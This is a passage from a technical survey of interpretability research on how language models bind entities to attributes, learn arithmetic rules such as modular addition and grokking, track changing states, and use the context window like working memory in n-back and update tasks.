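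### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced how a tag leads attention to the right word in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, then Carla might fill a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

The researchers call the recurring step a lookback. The model first copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where the model will use the payload. An attention head then forms a query from the pointer and a matching key from the address, and retrieves the payload as the value. An induction head makes only one such copy, because the repeated token itself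 supplies the query.

The model answers the question about Carla with two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and objects contain ordering IDs, which say whether each came first or second. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains copies of both IDs as an address. Its payload is an ordering ID of its own, "second drink".
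3. Copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup reach the final position by layer 34. They match the address at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
4. This ID now becomes a pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the same ID at "coffee", and attention fetches the word itself.

The evidence for the last two steps comes from a patching experiment. In a second story, Carla comes first and pours tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Copying the final position's vector from this story into the original after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch made it answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. This result makes sense only if the vector encoded "first drink" at that stage and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

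The model uses another lookback when the prompt says that one character can see the other. At first, it seems to keep this information at the sentence that states it. Patching this sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the observed drink, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did. This would be expected if the address and the pointer have to match, since changing only one breaks the link. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, though it is probably the ordering ID of the character being observed.

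They found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They suggest that models place addresses in advance because the model processes the story before the question is available. But each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly. The stories also had two characters and two objects, so an ordering ID only had to distinguish first from second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that such IDs alone would be unreliable for the tenth of twenty characters.

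### Several relations for each entity

When a text gives several facts about each person, a tag that only links a person to a city is not enough. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To answer a question about where Jose lives, the model has to select the right one of his two cities. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) argue in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models arrange such facts in a grid, with one coordinate for the entity and one for the relation.

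A regression predicted both coordinates from the vectors at the attribute words, mainly in the 15th layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When a word's vector was moved across the plane of the two strongest directions, the word's logit was highest in its own cell and fell gradually towards the neighbouring ones. Disturbing the vectors within this plane reduced accuracy substantially, while doing so in random directions had little or no effect.

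Dai and colleagues studied how a question selects a cell by using analogies such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" In their account, "Perm" supplies the relation, "Jose" supplies the entity, and the final position combines them. If "Phoenix" replaces "Perm", the answer is "Austin", but moving the relation coordinate at "Phoenix" one step along should favour "Berlin". Such patches lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one in all five types of text they tried. The grid also appeared in Qwen3-8B.

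The evidence that this grid affects retrieval is good, because the patches changed the relation without changing the entity. It is less clear what the coordinates mean. The regression labels recorded the order in which entities and relations first appeared, so a fit to them can't show by itself whether the second column means "lives in" or "the second fact about each person".

### When models retrieve the wrong attribute

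Models recall pairs less accurately as lists grow. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of nouns paired with action words, followed by filler and a question about one noun. They recorded the number of pairs at which recall first fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's recall of a single pair. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the test's maximum.

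Size alone doesn't explain the range. Five Pythia models between 410 million and 12 billion parameters all scored between 3 and 6, while Qwen2.5 reached 24 with 3 billion parameters and only 16 with 7 billion. In a separate measurement of smaller models, the midpoint increased by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of size, but this trend is based on 11 models from four families. The two measurements also gave different results for the GPT-2 models, which scored 3 in the first but could not reliably recall even one pair in the second.

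Recall declined gradually in these models, so the midpoint is not a number of slots that the model can fill without error. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the decline with the curve

$$r(K)=\frac{1}{1+(K/K_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs, $K_{50}$ is the midpoint, and $r$ is the share of single-pair performance above chance that remains. Their estimates of the steepness $\beta$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. With a midpoint of 10 and the steepest of these curves, a model would keep about 90% of its performance with 3 pairs, 50% with 10 and 22% with 20.

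A model may link a noun to its action word and still answer wrongly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained linear probes to read the right action word from the residual stream at the end of the question. Each list had eight pairs, so a random choice among the listed words would be right 12.5% of the time. On questions the models answered wrongly, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, and 65% for OPT-1.3B, the best case. When the question named a different noun and the list stayed the same, the probes' output changed appropriately, so they were not just picking up words from the list or the most recent pair.

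The researchers then pushed the residual stream from the average vector for the model's answer towards the average vector for the probe's answer, without using the correct answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, but it also turned 3% to 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. Random pushes of the same size corrected at most 18% of errors. A second implementation with a fixed layer did worse, correcting no more than 19% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family.

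Some binding errors seem to arise late, after information about the right pair has reached the final position. Most probably do not, since the average probe was still wrong on two thirds of the errors. The successful repairs are also ambiguous, because the added direction represents a particular action word and may favour that word directly without restoring the link between noun and action. Stronger models make few of these errors. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of the questions correctly, which left too few failures to analyse.

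### How this differs from assigning a variable

Models represent that two things in a text belong together, in a form that doesn't depend on what the things are. The tag exchanges and the "beer" answers are strong evidence for this. Binding IDs carry over from food to capital cities, so information about how the two things are related must come at least partly from elsewhere, such as the surrounding words or the second coordinate that Dai and colleagues describe.

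A language model links entities to attributes less strictly than a computer program assigns values to variables. After `bob = "Rome"`, looking up `bob` returns "Rome" however many other variables exist. A language model combines several imperfect signals, and when they are weak or disagree, it can retrieve a nearby entity's attribute instead. Retrieval is dependable in short lists because the signals agree, but dependable retrieval isn't guaranteed in long ones.

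Text can also change an entity's attribute, much as a program can replace a variable's value. If the text later says that Bob has moved to Oslo, the causal mask prevents this from altering the cached entry for "Rome", so the model has to prefer the newer entry or record the change at a later position. Dai and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kim and Schuster in which language models could learn to follow such changes, but models trained only on text did not do so consistently and got worse as the situations became more complex. The architecture does allow a better solution. Prakash and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a transformer trained on small symbolic programs progressed from shallow shortcuts to a fully systematic way of tracking variables.

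## Rules that training writes into the weights

Llama has to infer the ABA rule from the examples in its prompt, but a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" doesn't explain subtraction, so whatever procedure leads to "158" must be in the parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts its training text better. It doesn't specify a procedure, so the model could learn a table of answers, a general method or something in between.

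### Addition on a circle

The clearest example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and took two numbers and an equals sign as input. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

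Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the trained parameters. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, it would work as follows:

1. The embedding places the seven numbers on a circle, 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°, and the network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. At the equals sign, the attention heads bring together information from both numbers.
3. Attention and the MLP layer combine this information into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The sum is 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°.
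4. The output matrices compare this direction with the angle of every possible answer. The number 2 is at 102.9°, so it gets the highest logit.

The third step relies on a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ is the angle between neighbours on the circle. For 5 and 4, the right-hand side is $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43)$, or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The rule requires products, which a fixed weighted sum of the inputs can't compute. Attention can help compute them because a head multiplies its values by weights that also depend on the two numbers, and the MLP neurons compute the remaining products.

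With one circle, the right answer barely beats its neighbours. The network therefore uses several circles, on which consecutive numbers are different distances apart, and adds up the results:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

In this formula, $c$ is a possible answer, $P$ is the modulus, $k$ identifies the circle and $\alpha_k$ is the circle's strength. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 on three circles of equal strength:

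| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All three circles agree only on 2. Using several circles matters more modulo 113, because a single circle with $k=1$ would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

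The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas based on one circle each, accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five circles from the logits made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%. So the network uses the circles, and the rest of the logits slightly harms its predictions. This is unusually complete evidence for an algorithm in a trained network, although the network is tiny and does only this task.

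More recent studies confirm parts of this account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies networks trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. In each language, five wave patterns in the MLP activity were necessary and sufficient to preserve the network's performance. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small model that adds variables as well as plain numbers. Attention finds the operands, and the second layer's MLP is critical to the addition. The vector that enters this MLP is much the same whether an operand was a number or a variable that the prompt had set to that number, so the rule for addition is separate from the lookup that finds the values.

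### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues' networks soon gave the right answer for every training pair, but they did poorly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking. If we judge by accuracy on new pairs, the networks seem to make no progress for thousands of passes and then suddenly find the rule.

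Since Nanda and colleagues knew which circles the final network used, they could check how far the network relied on them earlier in training. One measure was the loss with only the five circles left in the logits. The other was the loss on the training pairs with the circles removed, which shows how much the network relies on memorised answers. These measures divided training into three phases:

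| Passes through the data | Phase | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The network learns the training pairs without using the circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The circles take over on the training pairs, but results on new pairs hardly improve |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers disappear, and the loss on new pairs drops |

The mechanism for the rule therefore forms gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs rises. Presumably the remaining memorised answers interfere with new pairs until training removes them.

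The cleanup depends on weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero throughout training. Once the network has two ways to get the training pairs right, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller parameters, and the circles need smaller ones than thousands of memorised answers. The switch took much longer with less weight decay, and didn't happen without weight decay or a similar pressure.

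Grokking also requires scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough pairs, the networks improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time, so the delay isn't a necessary stage in learning a rule. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same dependence on scarce data for addition modulo 97, where training on only 20% of the pairs was critical for producing the delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the formation of the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network are well placed by chance before training and win out over the rest.

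### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

A network can reach perfect accuracy on modular addition without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' angle-adding procedure the Clock, and found a second procedure, the Pizza, in a network whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value.

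The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For example, 5 and 4 add up to 2 modulo 7, and their midpoint lies at 231.4°. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which have the same sum, lies at 51.4°, exactly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs whose sum is 2 lie on the same line through the centre of the circle. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP layer can compute easily, but no multiplication.

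The two procedures give different logits on each circle:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example modulo 7, it is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.90 for 5 + 4, 0.62 for 0 + 2 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. The Pizza is therefore weakest for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines run close together. Other circles compensate because different pairs are opposite each other on them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network.

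Zhong and colleagues blended each head's attention weights with constant ones to see what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. Networks tended to learn the Clock when their attention was mostly normal and the Pizza when it was mostly constant. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the Clock. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks were also perfectly accurate on new pairs, but how they add is largely unknown.

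*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the Clock occurs in practice. The paper re-examines two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, one classed as a Clock and one as a Pizza, by grouping the neurons that respond to the same circle. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of their variance. The neurons in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern that was meant to identify a Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that transformers and networks without attention all learn one general procedure, similar to working out a number from its remainders.

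The disc is good evidence that the two kinds of network resemble each other at the start of the MLP layer. But when Zhong and colleagues compared outputs, they found that the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network, which a shared first step doesn't explain. Networks with constant attention also learned the task, so this rule doesn't require attention that adapts to its input. Li and Webb found much the same for ABA.

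### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns addition from ordinary text, along with everything else, and may never be under the pressures that push a small network towards one neat procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers that each model represents as single tokens, which in Llama3-8B means numbers up to 1,000.

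Patching showed that in Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to achieve nearly all of the performance. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a number being even or lying within a certain range. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range.

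No such neuron can find 158 alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts those that end in 8. Then 158 is the only result that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It generalises beyond a memorised table because each heuristic covers many arithmetic problems, but it includes no step-by-step method such as subtracting digit by digit.

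The main ablation test removed all neurons of one heuristic type. On prompts that fitted the type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is what we would expect if several heuristics support each answer. Prompts that the model answered wrongly matched more heuristic neurons than prompts it answered correctly, but those neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support.

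Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually, without a late switch from memorising to generalising. They examined the model from 23,000 training steps, when it first did arithmetic well, to 143,000. The heuristics that lasted to the end already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance at each earlier stage. This suggests that grokking on small tables is a poor guide to how language models learn arithmetic, though the analysis would have missed a switch before 23,000 steps.

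Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic themselves and matched a neuron to a type if the two overlapped by at least 60%. A neuron could therefore be classified as a loose heuristic when it was part of a more systematic method. The models also process "226" as one token, which makes the usual digit-by-digit method hard to learn.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found similar partial answers. According to a review of the paper, the model adds with learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It would contribute to both 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, but the model needs other features to get the tens right.

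A feature for final digits repeats every ten numbers, so it is also a wave. Other studies use waves to describe arithmetic in language models. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study found that MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer, while attention layers use fast waves to work out remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the sum.

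### One adding mechanism for months, hours and numbers

The best evidence that such pieces form an organised whole comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the twelve months in a circle, rather than adding modulo 12 on that circle.

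To show this, Feucht and colleagues searched for the few directions in the residual stream that represent the sum, and patched only those. Copying them from "6+8=" into any question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying them from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14 or sometimes 114. Counting both answers, the patch produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never a month. Results were similar for weekdays and hours.

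Most of the addition happens in the MLP at layer 18, mainly in 28 of its neurons, or 0.2% of the total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "four hours after 18:00", the group with period 2 indicates that the sum is even, and the group with period 10 indicates that it ends in 2. The groups with longer periods distinguish 22 from 12 or 42. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers such as 21 and 23.

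Any one of these neurons looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they compute the sum modulo several numbers at once, much as Nanda and colleagues' network uses several circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about the addition circuit, whose parallel computations are each ambiguous but together identify one answer. "Bag of heuristics" therefore understates the structure in how Llama-3.1-8B adds small numbers. The phrase may still suit other operations, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

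Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only forward steps in time. To change its answers by adjusting the waves directly, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that something else also helps determine the answers. Other models may differ. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, the way the text splits into tokens determines whether waves emerge. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and chance and the training algorithm determine which representation results.

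### Following a changing state

Some rules apply repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and someone makes four swaps by position: first and second, second and third, first and second, first and third. The order changes to BAC, BCA, CBA and back to ABC. The standard model of such a process is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. A person follows the cups one swap at a time, but a transformer processes all the swaps in parallel and has only as many sequential steps as layers.

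*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) showed that a transformer can replace a long series of steps with a few parallel layers, and that ordinary training produces such shortcuts. For some automata, the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. For example, the state of a lamp with separate on and off buttons depends only on the last button pressed, and a single attention head could find that press however many came before it.

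The cups need more work because every swap matters. One shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps before applying them to the cups. The first two swaps together move the first cup to the end, and the last two move the last cup to the front. These moves cancel out, so the order stays ABC. Repeatedly combining pairs takes two rounds for 4 swaps, three for 8 and ten for 1,000. A 2026 proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* extends this kind of construction to processes built from simpler ones by giving each simpler process its own block of layers.

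*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) finds that language models trained or fine-tuned on rearrangements like these learn one of two mechanisms. The associative algorithm resembles combining neighbouring moves, as above. The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. An even number can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, so this check rules out half of the six possible orders. The model then chooses among the remaining three by combining moves.

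Combining moves appears to be the harder part of the second mechanism for language models. With three cups, a model that managed only the parity check would be right a third of the time, compared with a sixth by guessing. It would seem to partly follow the cups when it had only counted the swaps. Neither mechanism goes through the orders one by one, so correct answers don't show that a model represents each intermediate state.

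### Two-step inference without writing

In other tasks, the steps are facts rather than moves. If a model has learned that Ann's boss is Bob and that Bob was born in Oslo, it can work out where Ann's boss was born, but only by identifying Bob first. With chain of thought, it could write "Bob" before answering. Otherwise, one layer has to produce something that stands for Bob for a later layer to use.

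*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) tested whether transformers can learn this from examples. They could, but only when training continued long after they had fitted the examples, a process called grokking. In the trained models, earlier layers find the person in the middle and later layers look up the fact about that person.

Feucht and colleagues' questions about months also require two unwritten steps, adding the numbers and converting the sum to a month, and these can fail separately. Llama-3.1-8B answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, yet copying its activity into an addition problem can produce the right sum, 30. The sum was right for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, so in those cases the addition had worked and the conversion had failed. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model makes this conversion.

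### When a learned solution is a rule

On inputs like those in the training data, a rule can be hard to tell from a large enough set of heuristics. A learned solution counts as a rule if the same mechanism also gives the right answers on kinds of input that training didn't cover, provided the network can take them as input. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, has no token for 113, so 113 + 1 can't test whether it learned a rule.

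That network has learned a rule by a weaker version of this test. It correctly answered nearly all of the 70% of pairs it had not seen in training, and the ablations show that it used the circles to do so. But each number had appeared in dozens of training pairs, so only the combinations were new. The rule also does not cover remainders in general, because the circles fit only the modulus 113 and the network would have to learn addition modulo 127 separately.

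Llama-3.1-8B applies one adding mechanism to numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Yet it failed when Feucht and colleagues asked it for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though it can convert a sum of 14 into February when adding months. Someone who knew the general rule for remainders could do both. "Close enough?" describes a model whose wrong answers in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal signal for the carried digit over a boundary. These errors look more like a rule carried out imprecisely than a missing rule.

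The natural test for the cups is a longer sequence of swaps. A model that combines moves in pairs, with one layer for each round, can handle 16 swaps in four layers but not 17. So it can have the right rule for combining moves and still fail on longer sequences. To decide whether it has the rule, researchers would have to check whether its errors begin when a sequence needs more rounds than the model has layers.

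Two-step inference is the clearest case of a rule that covers less than it seems to. The transformers in "Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" could combine facts in new ways if those facts had appeared in other two-step examples during training, but they failed with facts they had seen only on their own. The likely reason is that the second lookup happens in later layers, and nothing in training had caused those facts to be stored there as well. The networks did generalise to such facts when the task was to compare two people's ages. In that task, both ages can be retrieved from the same early layers, so one stored copy of each fact is enough.

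## The context window as working memory

Llama-3.1-8B has a mechanism for addition in its parameters, but when it adds 6 and 8, those numbers come from the prompt. The context window keeps such material available while the model works on it. Working memory does this in people, so researchers often describe the context window as a model's working memory. The comparison fits some properties of working memory better than others.

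### What psychologists mean by working memory

Working memory holds a limited amount of information for a short time so that a person can use and change it. Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head has to hold both numbers, work out that 7 and 8 make 15, keep the 5, carry the 1 and then ignore the 15. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* describes Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 proposal that a central executive controls two short-term stores, one for words and one for images and locations. People can keep words in memory by silently repeating them.

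George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks, or groups that a person treats as units. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises the groups. The limit also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits or six words, but can hold only four or five colours, or one or two shaded cubes. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled about three chunks when Chen and Cowan stopped them from silently repeating the items, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

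Psychologists disagree about why working memory is limited. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a common view that people have a fixed amount of attention for keeping items active, whereas Baddeley attributes the limit to the separate stores. Klaus Oberauer explains it by interference. In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* (2013), Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer describe working memory as a system for building, maintaining and rapidly updating bindings, such as which word is third in a list. On their account, these bindings interfere with one another, which limits the complexity of the structures a person can hold in mind.

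Working memory also has to discard outdated information. *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources* (Taylor, Tomić and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone on the way to a shop who learns that they should buy apple juice instead of orange juice. They have to discard the old item and use the freed capacity for the new one. If the orange juice still comes to mind in the shop, psychologists call this proactive interference, which means that older information disrupts the recall of newer information. In retroactive interference, newer information disrupts the recall of older information.

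### A store that only grows

In a standard transformer, each new token adds keys and values to the cache at every layer. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Its keys and values are 128 numbers long, and each number takes up 2 bytes. One token therefore adds

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} = 320\ \text{KiB}$$

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A text of 131,072 tokens takes up 40 GiB, about 30% as much as the model's 70 billion parameters at the same precision. Each layer has 64 query heads, so the same text would need 320 GiB if every one of them had its own keys and values.

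This store has no equivalent of a four-chunk limit. The 24 letters in a typical memory test take up 7.5 MiB at one token each. Entries never fade, so they need no maintenance.

Updating works very differently from the shopping list, because outdated entries stay in the cache. "Rome" is still there after Bob has moved to Oslo. Xie's *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every cache entry takes part in every attention step and that standard attention cannot selectively inhibit outdated entries. A head can still give "Rome" a weight close to zero, but it has to do so again for each new query.

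*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) cites an analysis in which models answered questions about changing situations by collecting the relevant facts when they reached the question, instead of updating a running state. They accounted for removed items through a fragile suppression signal.

### Comparing letters in a sequence

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. People see one letter after another and say whether each matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of "k r t r" is a match. The last letter of "r k t r" is a lure, because the earlier "r" is three places back. Most people do much worse by $N=3$.

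In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters. They measured performance with $d'$, which is 0 at chance and rises as the model distinguishes matches from non-matches more reliably. At $N=3$, $d'$ fell to about 1, their threshold for a capacity limit, so they concluded that the model's limit was much like that of people. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

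Some models, however, were doing a different task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) had models name the earlier letter as well as judge whether it matched the current one. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time on 2-back, because it kept naming the letter one place back. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted towards 1-back as its own errors accumulated in the context. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back, it scored 57%, or 72% after worked examples of every task from 1-back upwards. Its match judgments on 10-back were then 85% correct, but always answering "different" would have scored 67%.

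Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for a cause in a transformer with one layer and one head. As $N$ increased, its attention became more spread out and its accuracy fell. They suggested that attention can't concentrate well enough on the right letter. But most of their variants with more layers or heads stayed above 95% accuracy.

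*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) later tested this explanation in 15 pretrained models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The study gave the models the correct answers for all earlier letters, so errors couldn't accumulate. Median $d'$ still fell from 2.57 at $N=1$ to 0.91 at $N=4$. On 2-back, the models accepted 79% of lures one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

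When the models missed a true match, the most important heads had usually attended to the right letter, attending elsewhere in only 16% of misses on 2-back and 7% on 3-back. On lure errors, they mostly attended to the lure, as expected of heads that attend to repeats of the current letter. But a linear probe on the residual stream could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, so the models had computed where the matching letter was but made little use of that information.

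Gong then concentrated the attention of the top three heads, which raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about letter identity from every position except the correct one raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and $N$. In Qwen2.5-14B, this raised $d'$ on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the model's normal 2.42 on 2-back. The method isn't a remedy, because it requires knowing the correct position in advance, but it is good evidence that the other letters interfere with the decision.

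Attention doesn't inherently cause the interference. Two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on this task showed no decline up to 6-back. Their first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the next step can compare the two letters directly. Pretrained models have enough layers to do this, but seem not to have learned to do it without interference.

### A stream of updates

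In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) used a test that is simpler than the n-back task and closer to what people usually ask of a language model. The model reads a stream of updates and reports the latest values. A short stream might read "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; tools: hammer". The current values are "Pollock" and "hammer", and the old values, "Braque" and "plunger", could interfere.

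The main experiment used 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values, and mixed their updates in random order. The model then had to give the latest value for each category. Wang and Sun tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates per category. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all except one fell to zero.

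With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and under the heaviest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of a random order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed.

More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the text the same and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with all 46, so length can't be the only cause. The test doesn't isolate the effect of old values either, because each category had at least 124 of them in both conditions. The conditions differed only in how many current values the model had to find for one reply,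 and it could ignore the old values when it had to find just two.

The effect of longer values is also ambiguous. Wang and Sun joined several words into one value, such as "RulerHammerScaffolding", with 20 updates per category. Every model scored below 40% with ten-word values, and most scored close to zero at the greatest length. Wang and Sun compared this to the finding that people remember fewer long words than short ones, and inferred that all these loads draw on one limited resource. But a longer value gives a model more chances to miscopy a word. If it got each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

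### Model size and window length

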